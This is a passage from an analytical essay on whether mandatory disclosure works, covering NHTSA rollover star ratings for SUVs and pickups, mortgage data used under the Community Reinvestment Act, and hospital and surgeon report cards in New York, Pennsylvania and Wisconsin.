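| 5 | 1.45 or more | Less than 10% |
| 4 | 1.25 to 1.44 | 10% to 20% |
| 3 | 1.13 to 1.24 | 20% to 30% |
| 2 | 1.04 to 1.12 | 30% to 40% |
| 1 | 1.03 or less | 40% or more |

The vehicle in the example gets three stars, and its rollover risk is about 28%, estimated from the cut-offs on either side. This is the chance that it will roll over in a single-vehicle crash, usually because it has left the road and hit a curb, a ditch or soft soil. The figure does not measure how likely a driver is to have such a crash.

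Manufacturers had suggested the static stability factor in 1973 as an alternative to the driving tests that NHTSA wanted to require. General Motors thought that publishing it might help customers choose. By 2000 their trade association, the Alliance of Automobile Manufacturers, was arguing that drivers and roads mattered far more and that the factor explained only 3% to 8% of the variation in rollovers between vehicles. In NHTSA's analysis, which adjusted for differences in how states report crashes, the factor accounted for 73% of the variation between models, and driver and road conditions accounted for 58%.

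The results differ mainly because the Alliance counted the type of collision as a risk factor. Its category of single-vehicle crashes included collisions with animals, pedestrians and parked cars, which seldom cause a rollover. The vehicle's shape looks unimportant compared with the difference between hitting a deer and sliding into a ditch. NHTSA objected that the same method could "demonstrate" that seat belts have almost no benefit. The National Academies' *Summary, Major Findings, and Recommendations for a Future Approach*, from a review Congress had requested, supported NHTSA on this point and found a strong link between the static stability factor and the outcomes of real crashes.

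The factor is also hard to game. Honda and the Alliance warned that manufacturers would design for the test, but making a vehicle lower or wider to improve its rating also makes it less likely to roll over. NHTSA contrasted the factor with another measure of stability, which a manufacturer could improve by reducing the tires' grip, which makes the vehicle harder to control.

### What changed in SUVs and pickups

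One SUV model earned four stars in 2001, and 24 did by 2005. The Transparency Policy Project reports that only one model still received as few as two stars in 2005. These counts overstate the change, because manufacturers were launching new models and NHTSA was measuring more models. Walz, for example, had measurements for 15 car-based SUVs in 2001 and 30 in 2003.

Sales-weighted averages are a better guide. The figures below come from Walz up to 2003 and after that from a later NHTSA report, *Trends and Rollover-Reduction Effectiveness of Static Stability Factor in Passenger Vehicles* (Pai, 2017).

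| Model year | Average factor, SUVs | Average factor, pickups |
|---|---|---|
| 1998 | 1.10 | 1.17 |
| 2000 | 1.11 | 1.18 |
| 2001 | 1.14 | 1.18 |
| 2003 | 1.17 | 1.18 |
| 2004 | 1.17 | 1.21 |
| 2008 | 1.20 | 1.20 |
| 2009 | 1.21 | 1.18 |
| 2013 | 1.21 | 1.18 |

On NHTSA's original curve, the average SUV's risk of rolling over in a single-vehicle crash fell from about 32% in 2000 to about 23% in 2013, which raised its rating from two stars to three.

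Pickups were rated the same way, but the average pickup was no more stable after ten years of ratings. The average apparently fell from 1.21 in 2004 to 1.18 in 2013, but the 2004 figure covers only 45% of the pickups sold, and Walz's average for 2003 was already 1.18. The drop between 2008 and 2009 rests on fuller data, and Pai suggests it happened because heavy-duty pickups had become more popular.

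### Rival explanations

Much of the rise among SUVs came from crossovers, which combine features of a car and an SUV and are less top-heavy than traditional truck-based models. Crossovers grew from 5.5% of SUV sales in 1997 to 36.8% in 2003. The ratings cannot have started this trend, because NHTSA noted in January 2001 that car-based SUVs were already gaining popularity without them.

Walz's figures make it possible to separate the growth of crossovers from improvements within each type.

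| | 2000 | 2003 |
|---|---|---|
| Crossovers' share of SUV sales | 15.4% | 36.8% |
| Average factor, crossovers | 1.19 | 1.22 |
| Average factor, other SUVs | 1.10 | 1.13 |

If neither type had become more stable, the larger share of crossovers would have raised the overall average from 1.11 to 1.13:

(0.632 × 1.10) + (0.368 × 1.19) = 1.13

With the actual factors for 2003, the same sum gives 1.16. (Walz's published average is 1.17 because it covers a larger share of crossovers than of other SUVs.) More than half of the rise therefore came from higher factors within each type, although the 2000 figure for crossovers is based on only four models and may be too low.

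Truck-based SUVs continued to improve after 2003. Pai puts their average at 1.14 in 2004 and 1.19 in 2013, while the average for crossovers fell from 1.25 to 1.22. This is the best evidence that manufacturers made truck-based SUVs more stable, but Pai also reports that manufacturers were redesigning truck-based models as crossovers, which could explain some of the increase. If they converted the most top-heavy ones first, the average of the rest would rise without any change to those vehicles.

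Electronic stability control, which brakes individual wheels when a vehicle starts to skid, cannot explain a higher static stability factor because it does not change a vehicle's width or height. But it probably did more to prevent rollovers than the increase in the factor. Pai estimates that each increase of 0.01 in the factor lowers the odds that a light truck or van will roll over in a single-vehicle crash by 5.75%. At that rate, the rise from 1.17 to 1.21 would lower the odds by about 21%, compared with the 69% reduction from stability control.

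The original rating gave no stars for stability control. Continental Teves, BMW, Toyota and others complained about this. NHTSA replied that nobody had yet supplied data on how well the technology worked, and it only listed the models that offered it. For the first three years, manufacturers could therefore earn stars by changing a vehicle's shape but not by adding stability control, which turned out to be the more effective remedy.

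Insurers' ratings are unlikely to have caused the change in SUVs' shape. The Government Accountability Office's *Vehicle Safety* (2005) compared NHTSA's testing program with four others, and only NHTSA's tested for rollover. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which US auto insurers fund, ran front and side crash tests, so its ratings gave manufacturers no direct reason to lower an SUV's center of gravity.

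Lawsuits might have given manufacturers a reason to make SUVs more stable, since a design that contributes to deaths can cost its maker heavily in court, but none of these evaluations measured that effect. Fear of a federal standard probably mattered little at first, because NHTSA had repeatedly declined to set one. Congress ordered a standard in 2005, which may have sped up the adoption of stability control. Neither threat explains why SUVs became more stable and pickups did not, because both applied to pickups too.

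### Buyers, manufacturers and the design cycle

If the action cycle worked as described, buyers would use the stars to avoid top-heavy models, and manufacturers would notice the lost sales. The National Academies looked for data on whether buyers used the ratings but could not obtain any. NHTSA had tried out its wording on focus groups but had not tested on a large scale whether people could apply it. The reviewers also worried that buyers would confuse the rollover stars, which describe the chance that a crash will become a rollover, with crash-test stars, which describe the chance of serious injury in a crash.

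The ratings came too late for many buyers to use. GAO found that by February 2004, when NHTSA published its brochure for that model year, Americans had already bought 7.7 million new vehicles, over 46% of the total. NHTSA printed 25,000 copies of the brochure. Its ratings website had about 4.3 million visits in 2004, but some visitors were looking for crash-test results.

GAO concluded that the whole testing program was "successful in encouraging manufacturers to make safer vehicles", based on improvement in frontal and side crash ratings. The Transparency Policy Project applies that quotation to the rollover ratings. It also reports that manufacturers used the rollover ratings in television and print advertisements, which suggests that they expected buyers to care.

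The star cut-offs would allow a better test. A model with a factor of 1.13 carries almost the same risk as one with 1.12 but gets an extra star. If buyers respond to the stars, sales of the first model should rise relative to the second once the ratings appear.

There is some evidence that manufacturers responded before any rollover ratings appeared. In January 2001, NHTSA wrote that its proposed star levels "may have become design goals for manufacturers". It kept the cut-offs partly so that companies already working toward them would not lose credit for their improvements. But the only evidence the agency mentioned for this belief was press accounts and manufacturers' own reports of their efforts.

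Some of the apparent response also came too early for the ratings to have caused it. A major redesign takes three to four years. Mitsubishi lowered the center of gravity of its Montero SUV by about two inches for the 2000 model and widened its track, which was enough to add at least one star. It must have begun this work well before NHTSA proposed the ratings. The average SUV's jump from 1.11 to 1.14 came in the 2001 models, which manufacturers had also designed by the time of the proposal. Walz thought it unlikely that the ratings had influenced any designs by 2003.

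A manufacturer that started a redesign as soon as NHTSA announced its plan in June 2000 could have had the vehicle on sale in 2003 or 2004. One that first waited to see a year of sales under the new ratings would have started in 2002 and finished in 2005 or 2006, after NHTSA had changed the test. When design cycles are this long, companies that predict how buyers will respond have an advantage over those that wait to find out.

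The SUV average rose from 1.17 in 2004 to 1.21 in 2009, a timing consistent with manufacturers either reacting to buyers or anticipating them. Anticipation is more plausible, given the lack of evidence about buyers. If manufacturers did anticipate a reaction, they seem to have changed their designs mainly where they had an alternative that buyers already liked, such as crossovers.

### Why disclosure rules strengthen or decay

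The Firestone deaths explain how the ratings became law, but not why Congress and NHTSA kept strengthening them. Fung and colleagues asked in a 2002 paper why some disclosure rules improve over time while others stagnate. Disclosure imposes costs on a small number of organized firms, which know what they stand to lose. Its benefits are spread over many people, who each gain too little to make lobbying worthwhile. A scandal can temporarily overcome this imbalance and lead legislators to pass a rule, usually a weak compromise. When public attention fades, the firms regain their advantage.

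In this account, a rule grows stronger if it covers more of the problem, its figures become more accurate and more people use them. This tends to happen when organizations represent the users, or when some disclosers gain from disclosure and want more of it. *What Makes Transparency Sustainable?* (2009), the online edition of a chapter of *Full Disclosure*, gives examples of such disclosers. Several large food companies wanted nutrition labeling extended to businesses that the law had exempted. Restaurant associations in Los Angeles first opposed hygiene grades, then fought attempts by some ethnic restaurants to escape parts of the system.

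American unions have had to publish their finances since 1959, under a rule meant to deter corruption. Until 2000, members who wanted to see the reports had to visit a government reading room or pay for copies. The Labor Department answered only 8,000 requests in 1997, when the law covered 13 million members. The rule hardly changed for four decades because few unions had internal groups that could press for better reports, and union leaders had no reason to offer them.

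Rollover ratings had organized supporters. Consumers Union, Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, and the insurers' institute told NHTSA in 2000 that they wanted a minimum standard based on a road test. Manufacturers with good ratings could also advertise them. Congress had given NHTSA two years in the original law to develop a road test, so this improvement did not have to wait for another scandal. In 2005 Congress required rollover ratings on the stickers of new cars in showrooms.

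The road test began with the 2004 models. A driver steers sharply one way and then the other within about a second, at up to 50 miles per hour, in a vehicle loaded as if carrying five people. The vehicle fails if both wheels on one side lift more than two inches off the ground. The Transparency Policy Project calls the revised system more accurate, but GAO found that the test could change a vehicle's rating by at most half a star. About 95% of rollovers happen when a vehicle trips on something such as a curb or soft ground, which the test does not reproduce.

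The test may have mattered more as a reason to install stability control, which makes a vehicle less likely to tip. Among the SUVs Pai counted, models that failed the test made up 32% of sales in 2004, and from 2008 none failed. Manufacturers had other reasons to install the technology, so the improvement cannot all be attributed to the test. The Transparency Policy Project argues that the ratings sped up the introduction of stability control and so weakened the industry's opposition to a federal rollover standard. If so, disclosure worked partly by making regulation easier to pass.

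While Congress was strengthening the rollover ratings, the wider star system was becoming less informative. In the 2004 crash tests, over 95% of vehicles earned four or five stars. GAO warned that buyers could see little difference between vehicles and that manufacturers had little reason to improve them further. The A grade in Los Angeles had also become less informative, but the star ratings rose without lenient inspectors, because vehicles had become much better at passing a fixed test.

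A vehicle that NHTSA rated highly could still have a serious weakness. The insurers' institute ran a side-crash test that used a taller barrier than NHTSA's, shaped like the front of an SUV, and measured head injuries. NHTSA had given four or five stars to 21 of the 27 vehicles that the institute rated "Poor". The institute could change its tests whenever it chose, whereas NHTSA generally asked for public comment first.

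As vehicles improve, more of them earn high ratings on a fixed scale, and the ratings become less useful. This star inflation can happen even if firms don't lobby against disclosure. Manufacturers that advertise five stars have little reason to ask for a harder test, and buyers may not notice the problem because a high rating looks reassuring.

The bigger problem with the rollover ratings was that each star covered too wide a range of risk. Every ordinary car NHTSA tested from 2001 to 2003 earned four or five stars, but SUVs had much more room to improve. Under the original cut-offs, a vehicle with a static stability factor of 1.13 and a rollover risk of about 30% received three stars, as did one with a factor of 1.24 and a risk of about 21%. A manufacturer could therefore reduce the risk by that much without gaining a star. The National Academies recommended a finer scale, with either more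 categories or a score from 0 to 100. NHTSA kept the five stars, but by 2005 it was also publishing each vehicle's estimated percentage risk and showing how it compared with others of its type.

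## Mortgage lending data used by community groups and bank regulators

Congress made banks publish how many loans they made in each part of a city. This was meant to benefit borrowers, but ordinary borrowers did not read the tables. A family that wants a mortgage can do little with such figures, unlike a diner with a hygiene grade or a car buyer with a star rating. Fung and colleagues nonetheless rated mortgage disclosure "highly effective" because community groups and bank regulators used the figures on borrowers' behalf.

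### What banks had to publish

In the 1960s and 1970s, activists accused banks of redlining, which means refusing to lend in poor or minority neighborhoods regardless of the applicant's merits. The Chicago organizer Gale Cincotta and others wanted figures showing where each bank lent. According to the Transparency Policy Project's *Disclosing Lending Practices to Reduce Discrimination*, their bill passed the Senate by 47 votes to 45 and the House by 177 to 147, over the banks' opposition. In the *Home Mortgage Disclosure Act of 1975*, Congress found that some lenders had contributed to the decline of certain areas by failing to offer qualified applicants home loans on reasonable terms. Congress intended the disclosures for both citizens and public officials.

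The first reports gave the number of loans and the location of the properties, but nothing about the applicants. A low count could mean that a bank had turned people away or that few people had applied. In 1989, economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston, a regional branch of the US central bank, found that the number of mortgages relative to owner-occupied homes was 24% lower in the city's Black neighborhoods than in white ones, after allowing for income and wealth. They could not tell from the data whether lenders, sellers or real estate agents were responsible.

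Congress expanded the reports that same year, after community groups had lobbied for better data. Lenders had to report each application, whether they approved it, and the applicant's race, sex and income. Congress also extended the requirement to more lenders, including independent mortgage companies that take no deposits. The first expanded figures came out in October 1991 and showed that lenders rejected Black and Hispanic applicants two to three times as often as white applicants.

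### A bank that needs permission to merge

A second law, the Community Reinvestment Act of 1977 (CRA), made it possible to act on these figures. It told banks to help meet the credit needs of the places where they had branches, including lower-income neighborhoods. It gave regulators almost no direct penalties, but it required them to take public comments and to consider a bank's lending record when the bank asked to merge or expand. Community groups could therefore cite the figures in their comments on a bank's request.

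1. A bank asks its federal regulator for permission to buy another bank.
2. A group that has followed the bank's published figures objects that the bank takes deposits in certain neighborhoods but makes few loans there.
3. The regulator must weigh the bank's record, and can attach conditions to the merger or refuse it.
4. To avoid this, the bank negotiates with the group and signs a "CRA agreement" that commits it to specific lending targets.
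5. The group checks the next years' figures to see whether the bank has kept its promise.

An example with invented figures shows why a bank might negotiate with a small organization. Suppose a merger would save the bank $60 million a year, and an objection has a one-in-five chance of delaying it by six months. The expected cost of the objection is $6 million:

0.2 × ($60 million ÷ 2) = $6 million

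The bank therefore gains from any agreement that costs less than $6 million. A single organization can put this pressure on a bank, even if no one else has read the data, as long as it understands the tables and can object at the right moment. The pressure is intermittent, because a bank that doesn't plan to merge or expand loses little by ignoring the group.

For the first decade, the Community Reinvestment Act (CRA) posed little threat to banks. *The Twenty-Fifth Anniversary of the Community Reinvestment Act* (Apgar and Duda 2003) reports that 97% of examined banks received one of the top two ratings out of five. The ratings were secret, mergers were fairly rare, and regulators never refused a merger on CRA grounds. Some community groups still used the early lending figures to win agreements from banks.

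In 1989 the Federal Reserve refused to let Continental Bank buy a bank in Arizona, the first such refusal under the Community Reinvestment Act. The Fed cited Continental's inaccurate filings and its lack of effort to learn what credit the community needed or to advertise there, not its mortgage figures. The refusal still alarmed bank executives and encouraged community groups to concentrate on mergers. Congress made banks' ratings under the act public the same year. Mergers then became much more common, absorbing 2,829 banking institutions, 21% of the total, between 1993 and 1997.

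Some banks seem to have prepared for this scrutiny. *Regulatory incentives and consolidation* (Bostic, Mehran and colleagues, 2002) found that banks that directed more of their mortgage lending to lower-income people and neighborhoods were more likely to later acquire another bank. The link grew stronger between 1991 and 1995, as scrutiny increased, and was strongest among large banks, which faced the most scrutiny. These patterns would be harder to explain if the link arose only because well-run banks might both lend more widely and buy their rivals. This is good evidence that banks changed their lending in anticipation of scrutiny, though it doesn't show that they kept up the lending after their mergers.

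### The Boston study of rejected applications

Lenders responded to the 1991 figures by arguing that credit histories, debts and the size of the loan relative to the value of the home explained the difference in rejection rates. The reports left out this information, and community groups could not test the claim because only the lenders had it.

With the support of the other bank regulators, the Boston Fed collected the missing details from lenders in the Boston area for *Mortgage Lending in Boston* (Munnell, Browne and colleagues, 1992). The study covered every application for a conventional mortgage (one without government backing) that Black and Hispanic people made there in 1990, and a random sample of 3,300 applications from white people. It estimated how each factor affected the chance of rejection and tested whether race still mattered after accounting for the others.

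Differences in applicants' finances explained much of the gap in rejection rates, as the lenders had argued. Minority applicants had heavier debts and weaker credit histories on average. Before allowing for such differences, they were 2.7 times as likely to be rejected as white applicants, and afterward about 1.6 times as likely. Minority applicants with the same characteristics as the white applicants would still have been rejected 17% of the time, compared with 11% for the white applicants.

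Lenders approved 97% of minority applicants with spotless records, so the remaining gap came from applicants with some flaw, who made up more than 80% of all applicants. Lenders could overlook some flaws. For example, secondary-market guidelines suggested that total debt payments take no more than 36% of income, but let lenders exceed this limit if the applicant had other strengths that compensated. Munnell and colleagues concluded that lenders were more willing to overlook flaws in white applicants.

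Critics said that the study had omitted relevant variables, used the wrong model, relied on data containing errors and ignored racial differences in foreclosures. The reasoning behind the last objection is that if lenders demand more of minority applicants, the ones they approve should default less often than white borrowers. In a reply that shares the study's main title, *Mortgage Lending in Boston*, Browne reanalyzed the data to take account of the strongest objections and found that race still affected the chance of getting a mortgage.

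The foreclosure argument has a further weakness, because discrimination affects the maximum risk a lender will accept, while default rates reflect the average risk of its borrowers. Suppose a lender accepts white applicants with up to a 6% risk of default but minority applicants only up to 4%. If 80% of its white borrowers have a 1% risk and the rest have a 6% risk, their average is 2%. If 40% of its minority borrowers have a 1% risk and the rest have a 4% risk, their average is 2.8%. The minority borrowers default more often even though the lender holds them to a stricter standard.

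Browne reports that many lenders reviewed their practices because of the study and that regulators changed how they examined banks. Those changes depended on an expert user who could obtain more data than the law required lenders to publish. Munnell and colleagues had warned that examiners would seldom detect this kind of bias at a single bank, because most banks had few minority applicants and most rejected applications had some flaw that could justify the decision. Detecting the pattern required combining records from many banks.

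### Where the new loans came from

Lending to minority borrowers grew quickly in the 1990s. According to *The 25th Anniversary of the Community Reinvestment Act* (2002), by Harvard's Joint Center for Housing Studies, home-purchase loans in metropolitan areas rose 94% for Black borrowers, 140% for Hispanic borrowers and 27% for white borrowers between 1993 and 2000. Minority borrowers' share of these loans rose from 17% to 25%.

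Some of the increase reflected better reporting. Lenders reported 87.8% of loans insured by the Federal Housing Administration (FHA) in 1993 and 93.3% in 1996, which alone would make FHA lending appear to grow by 6%. Most of the growth was real, but it happened while incomes were rising, mortgage rates were modest, and computerized credit scoring was making it easier to judge risky applicants.

Government insurance was another major cause. The FHA insured 563,000 home-purchase loans in 1993, 22% of them to minority borrowers, and 847,000 in 2000, 40% of them to minority borrowers. Its loans to minority borrowers therefore rose by about 215,000, compared with a total increase of 435,000 in the metropolitan figures, though the comparison is rough because the two counts cover different areas. The Joint Center's breakdown by type of loan also suggests that government backing and high-cost lending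 played a large role. Prime loans, which are conventional loans on the best terms, made up 85% of the growth for white borrowers, 45% for Hispanic borrowers and 32% for Black borrowers.

Most of the growth also came from loans that regulators did not closely review under the Community Reinvestment Act. They closely reviewed only the loans that banks made in their "assessment areas", the places where the banks had branches. These loans rose from about 870,000 in 1993 (36.1% of 2.4 million home-purchase loans) to about 1,090,000 in 2000 (29.5% of 3.7 million), which accounts for only about a sixth of the total increase. These figures cover borrowers of every race and income, and banks made some of the other loans in places where they had no branches.

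Even so, banks that faced a full review lent differently. The table shows Apgar and Duda's figures for the share of each group's conventional prime home-purchase loans that went to lower-income borrowers or neighborhoods.

| Lender | 1993 | 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| Banks, inside their assessment areas | 29.7% | 31.4% |
| Banks, outside their assessment areas | 23.1% | 26.4% |
| Lenders not covered by the act | 20.0% | 26.3% |

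After adjusting for other influences on lending, Apgar and Duda report that the act may have raised the lower-income share of covered lenders' loans by 2.1 percentage points, from 30.3% to 32.4%. The estimated effect shrank from 3.7 points in 1993 to 1.6 in 2000. The comparison also depends on leaving out government-backed loans, which Apgar and Duda excluded because they saw lenders as mostly passing them on to investors. With these loans included, lenders outside the act had a slightly higher lower-income share in 2000 (34.1%) than banks did in their own assessment areas (33.7%).

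The economist Jeffery Gunther argued in *Should CRA Stand for "Community Redundancy Act"?* that the act was redundant. He credited the growth in low-income lending to deregulation and new technology, which had increased competition. Apgar and Duda suggest instead that the gap closed because banks learned to lend profitably in these markets and their competitors copied them. If so, the comparison understates what the act achieved. Their argument resembles the one about restaurant grades spilling over into the counties around Los Angeles. The lending figures do not show which explanation is right.

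### Separating disclosure from regulatory power

All the lenders in the table had to publish their figures by 1993, including those the act did not cover. The 2.1 points are therefore an estimate of what regulatory review and pressure from community groups added to the effect of disclosure. To estimate what disclosure added to the effect of regulation, researchers would need banks that faced the same merger reviews without publishing their loan figures, but the larger American banks have been subject to both laws since 1977.

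The timing of events does not separate the effect of disclosure from that of regulation either. Before 1989, banks published limited data and regulators seldom used their powers, and Congress concluded that little had changed. Detailed data, public ratings and the first refusal of a merger then all came within about two years. The Justice Department also began suing lenders for discrimination, which gave lenders another reason to change. Fung and colleagues' own Transparency Policy Project now says only that disclosure "might have contributed" to more lending to minorities, and that its effect is difficult to separate from that of other regulations.

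The best available estimate is a change of about two points among the most closely reviewed lenders, so the grade of "highly effective" is too generous. "Moderately effective" would fairly describe the two laws combined. Disclosure probably contributed, since community groups could hardly have challenged banks or checked their promises without it, but nobody has measured how much.

Later research has focused more on how lenders adapt to the Community Reinvestment Act (CRA). In *Strategically Staying Small*, Cespedes, Nickerson and Parra argue that some banks limit their growth to stay below the size at which heavier CRA duties begin. The UCLA Anderson Review's *Rise of Nonbank Lenders Undermines Community Reinvestment Act Effectiveness* describes traditional banks withdrawing from the neighborhoods the act is meant to help as lenders not covered by the act expand. Both findings concern the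 act's duties, so they do not isolate the effect of publishing the data.

Expert users are also unevenly distributed. The Joint Center for Housing Studies found that the act had little effect in rural areas, where many banks were too small for a full review and few places had strong community groups. As banks merged into national companies, local groups found it harder to win concessions from them.

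### What the subprime years revealed

Until 2004, lenders did not have to publish the price of any loan, so a company that charged a borrower 11% interest looked the same in the tables as one that charged 7%. The missing prices mattered more as lenders made more subprime loans, which carry higher rates and go to people with weaker credit. In the third quarter of 1999, more than half of new subprime loans carried rates above 10.5%, while prime loans cost 7% to 8%.

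Subprime specialists made 2% of refinancing loans in 1993 and 25% in 2000. Among higher-income minority borrowers who refinanced in 2000, 36% used one of these lenders, compared with 25% of lower-income white borrowers. Differences in credit history may explain part of this gap. But some subprime lenders used deceptive or aggressive sales tactics, and loans made that way would still raise the count of loans to minorities, so a rise in lending was the kind of effect Congress wanted only if the terms were fair.

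The threat of a merger challenge did not apply to most lending to lower-income borrowers or neighborhoods. This lending made up 34% of all mortgage loans in 2006, according to figures from the San Francisco Fed. Banks and their affiliates lending in their assessment areas accounted for only 10 of those 34 percentage points, banks lending elsewhere for 13, and independent mortgage companies for 11. The CRA is therefore unlikely to have been the main cause of the subprime boom, although these shares do not show how the loans under review performed. Relying on a few expert users also had limits, because community groups could read an independent mortgage company's figures but had no CRA merger review in which to use them.

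Adding prices to the data gave regulators a new use for it under the fair-lending laws, which cover lenders of every kind. From 2005 the Federal Reserve used the prices to choose which lenders to investigate more closely. By 2009 regulators had referred more than 100 lenders to the Justice Department for possible violations.

### Both laws in 2026

Lenders still have to publish their mortgage data. HousingWire's *Analysis shows proprietary reverse mortgages grew 118% in 2025* (July 2026) drew on the 2025 figures. The Community Reinvestment Act also remains in force, but two of the three federal bank regulators want to narrow it.

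The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation proposed new rules on July 31, without the Federal Reserve. Sweet (2026) reported in *Regulators propose overhaul to law governing how banks lend to low-and-middle income* that the proposal would raise the limit for a "small" bank from $412 million in assets to $1 billion. Only 86 banks, about 3% of the total, would face the full requirements. In September, Democrats on the House Financial Services Committee asked for more time to review the proposal, which is more than 400 pages long.

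The proposal would also affect the groups that use the data. Banks earn credit under the act for grants to community organizations, and the regulators want to ensure that this money is not "diverted to activist causes". Banks would have to collect more details about who receives their grants, and the rules would discourage grants to national organizations. The National Community Reinvestment Coalition (NCRC), an umbrella organization for community groups, could lose money. Relying on banks' grants is a weakness whether or not the proposal is adopted, because it gives a group a reason to be less critical of banks.

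The OCC has brought back a faster review for some mergers. NCRC objects that the OCC cannot properly assess in an expedited review whether the merged bank will serve its communities. The faster review would also leave groups less time to study a bank's lending and object before the regulator decides.

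## Hospital and surgeon report cards that patients rarely used

The heart-surgery report cards that New York and Pennsylvania began to publish in the early 1990s had few readers of any kind, whereas community groups and bank regulators read the mortgage figures on borrowers' behalf. Fung and colleagues rated the report cards ineffective. Yet deaths after heart surgery fell in both states, and some researchers concluded that surgeons and hospitals had improved even though patients ignored the ratings. If they are right, disclosure can work without the middle step of the action cycle, in which users act on the information.

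The report cards cover bypass surgery, in which a surgeon uses a blood vessel from elsewhere in the body to carry blood around a blocked heart artery. New York began publishing death rates for each hospital in December 1990 and for each surgeon in 1992, according to *Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003). Pennsylvania began publishing both in November 1992.

### Risk adjustment and the readers

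A raw death rate would make the surgeons who take the hardest cases look worst. Pennsylvania therefore uses hospital records, such as a patient's age, heart failure, dialysis and earlier heart surgery, to estimate how many of a surgeon's patients would have died under average care. It then compares actual deaths with expected deaths:

risk-adjusted rate = (actual deaths ÷ expected deaths) × state average

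Suppose the state's average death rate is 3%, and surgeons A and B each lose 6 of 200 patients, also 3%. If A's patients were sick enough that 8 deaths were expected, A's adjusted rate is 2.25% (6 ÷ 8 × 3%). If B's patients were healthier and only 4 deaths were expected, B's adjusted rate is 4.5%. The adjustment relies on patients' records, which may list diabetes for two patients without showing that one is far sicker, something a surgeon can see by examining them.

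Few patients saw the ratings. The trade-press article *How many patients really use quality report cards* quotes Eric Schneider and Arnold Epstein, who surveyed heart-surgery patients in Pennsylvania and found that the ratings had "virtually no direct impact" on their choice of hospital or surgeon. The Commonwealth Fund's *Patients may be making fatal mistake ignoring bypass ratings* reports that New York patients could greatly improve their chances by choosing a top performer, but that there was no real evidence they used the ratings to do so.

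Cardiologists made only moderate use of the ratings when referring patients to surgeons. *Influence of cardiac surgeon report cards on patient referral by cardiologists* (Brown, Epstein and Schneider, 2013) cites a 1996 survey in New York that found little effect on referrals. In a survey that the Commonwealth Fund describes, 38% of New York cardiologists said the reports affected their recommendations.

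Even so, *Do Bad Report Cards Have Consequences?* (Wang, Hockenberry and colleagues, 2010) found that in Pennsylvania from 1998 to 2005, surgeons with a poor rating, or none, performed fewer operations. Highly rated surgeons gained no patients, and hospitals' patient numbers did not change with their ratings. Wang and colleagues think doctors used the reports more than patients did. Poorly rated surgeons may also have chosen to operate less. One study the paper reviews found that New York hospitals with a high-mortality rating lost about 10% of their monthly bypass patients. Surveys of patients therefore understate how much users of the reports reacted.

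New York's risk-adjusted death rate after bypass surgery fell by 41%, from 4.17% in 1989 to 2.45% in 1992, according to the review *Public Reporting in Cardiothoracic Surgery* (2026). The report cards cannot account for the whole decline, because the first hospital ratings came out only at the end of 1990 and deaths after bypass surgery were falling nationwide.

### Public and private reports in Wisconsin

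A Wisconsin study compared public hospital ratings with private ones. In fall 2001 the Alliance, a group of Madison-area employers that buys health care jointly, published *QualityCounts*, a report that rated 24 hospitals on deaths and complications. It listed the hospitals in order of performance and highlighted the best in color. Some employers mailed it to their staff, and the Madison newspaper carried it as an insert.

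Hibbard, Stockard and Tusler randomly assigned the state's 98 other general hospitals to receive either a confidential report on their own performance or no report (*Does Publicizing Hospital Performance Stimulate Quality Improvement Efforts?*, 2003). They dropped seven hospitals that lacked usable data. Nine months after publication, they asked managers what their hospitals were doing to improve. *Hospital Performance Reports* (Hibbard, Stockard and Tusler, 2005) followed the results for two years.

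| | Public report | Private report | No report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospitals | 24 | 41 | 46 |
| Improvement activities in maternity care, out of 7 | 3.4 | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| Improvement activities in heart care, out of 4 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| Low scorers in maternity care working to reduce bleeding after delivery | 88% | 27% | 9% |
| Low scorers in maternity care still "worse than expected" two years later | 1 of 8 | Two-thirds of 15 | Almost two-thirds of 12 |

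(The groups add up to 111 hospitals, although the text of the 2003 paper gives the total as 115.)

Bleeding after delivery was a major cause of low maternity scores. Low-scoring hospitals with private reports knew as much about their results as those with public reports, but were far less likely to act on them. All three groups put most of their general improvement work into the same areas, such as pain control and preventing falls, so publication seems to have affected only the areas it covered. Heart-care scores followed the same pattern as maternity scores, but too few hospitals scored poorly for the result to be reliable.

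This comparison has a serious weakness because the publicly rated hospitals were not chosen at random. Only the comparison between private reports and no reports was randomized. The public report covered hospitals in the Alliance's area, and Hibbard and colleagues acknowledge that the employers' earlier campaigns may have made those hospitals more ready to respond. The three groups did not differ significantly at the start, but only 5% of the publicly rated hospitals had scored better than expected in maternity care, compared with 21% and 26% in the other two groups. The publicly rated hospitals therefore had more room to improve.

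The two-year result also depends on one hospital. When Hibbard and colleagues adjusted for hospital size and for how much the scores varied, public and private reports produced almost the same improvement, and both did better than no report. Public reports regained their advantage over private ones only when the researchers left out a large regional hospital whose rating had fallen. The only reason to exclude it was its result. The evidence that publication increased improvement work is therefore stronger than the evidence that it made care safer.

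Hibbard and colleagues examined 2,234 hospital stays by the Alliance members' employees and their families, from a year before the report to a year after it, and found no shift toward better-rated hospitals or away from worse ones. With so few stays spread across 24 hospitals, the study could have missed a modest shift. Switching hospitals was also difficult because more than 85% of local doctors belonged to groups tied to a single hospital, so patients usually had to change doctors too.

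The report did affect what people thought of the hospitals. Before publication, 40% of people surveyed could name a poorly rated hospital. Afterward, 63% of those who had seen or heard of the report could, though this fell to 46% after two years. At that point, only 10% of people who knew of the report said they had used it to choose or recommend a hospital, but almost half had talked to others about it.

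Managers had predicted much of this. Those at publicly rated hospitals with poor scores expected the report to harm their public image but not to affect their market share. They disliked the report and doubted its data more than managers at other hospitals did. Three-quarters of the low scorers still expected a better score in the next report, which they believed would appear in two years, but the Alliance did not issue it during the study. Of the publicly rated hospitals asked how their scores would rise, 15% mentioned only changes in how they coded patients' records, which would be gaming if the care stayed the same.

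### Surgeons who learned how they compared

The Wisconsin managers' answers suggest that they cared about more than revenue, but they do not show how much each motive contributed. In *Information and Quality When Motivation Is Intrinsic*, Kolstad (2013) used records of 89,406 operations to try to measure this for bypass surgeons in Pennsylvania.

Surgeons know how many of their patients die, but not how many an average colleague would have lost. The risk-adjusted rate lets them make that comparison. Kolstad used the gap between a surgeon's raw and risk-adjusted rates to measure how much news the report gave the surgeon. Surgeons A and B from the earlier example both thought of their mortality rate as 3%. A learns that his risk-adjusted rate is 2.25%, and B learns that his is 4.5%, which is worse news and a larger surprise. Kolstad found that surgeons who received more news did not gain or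 lose noticeably more patients than others, so he could study their response to the news separately from their response to demand.

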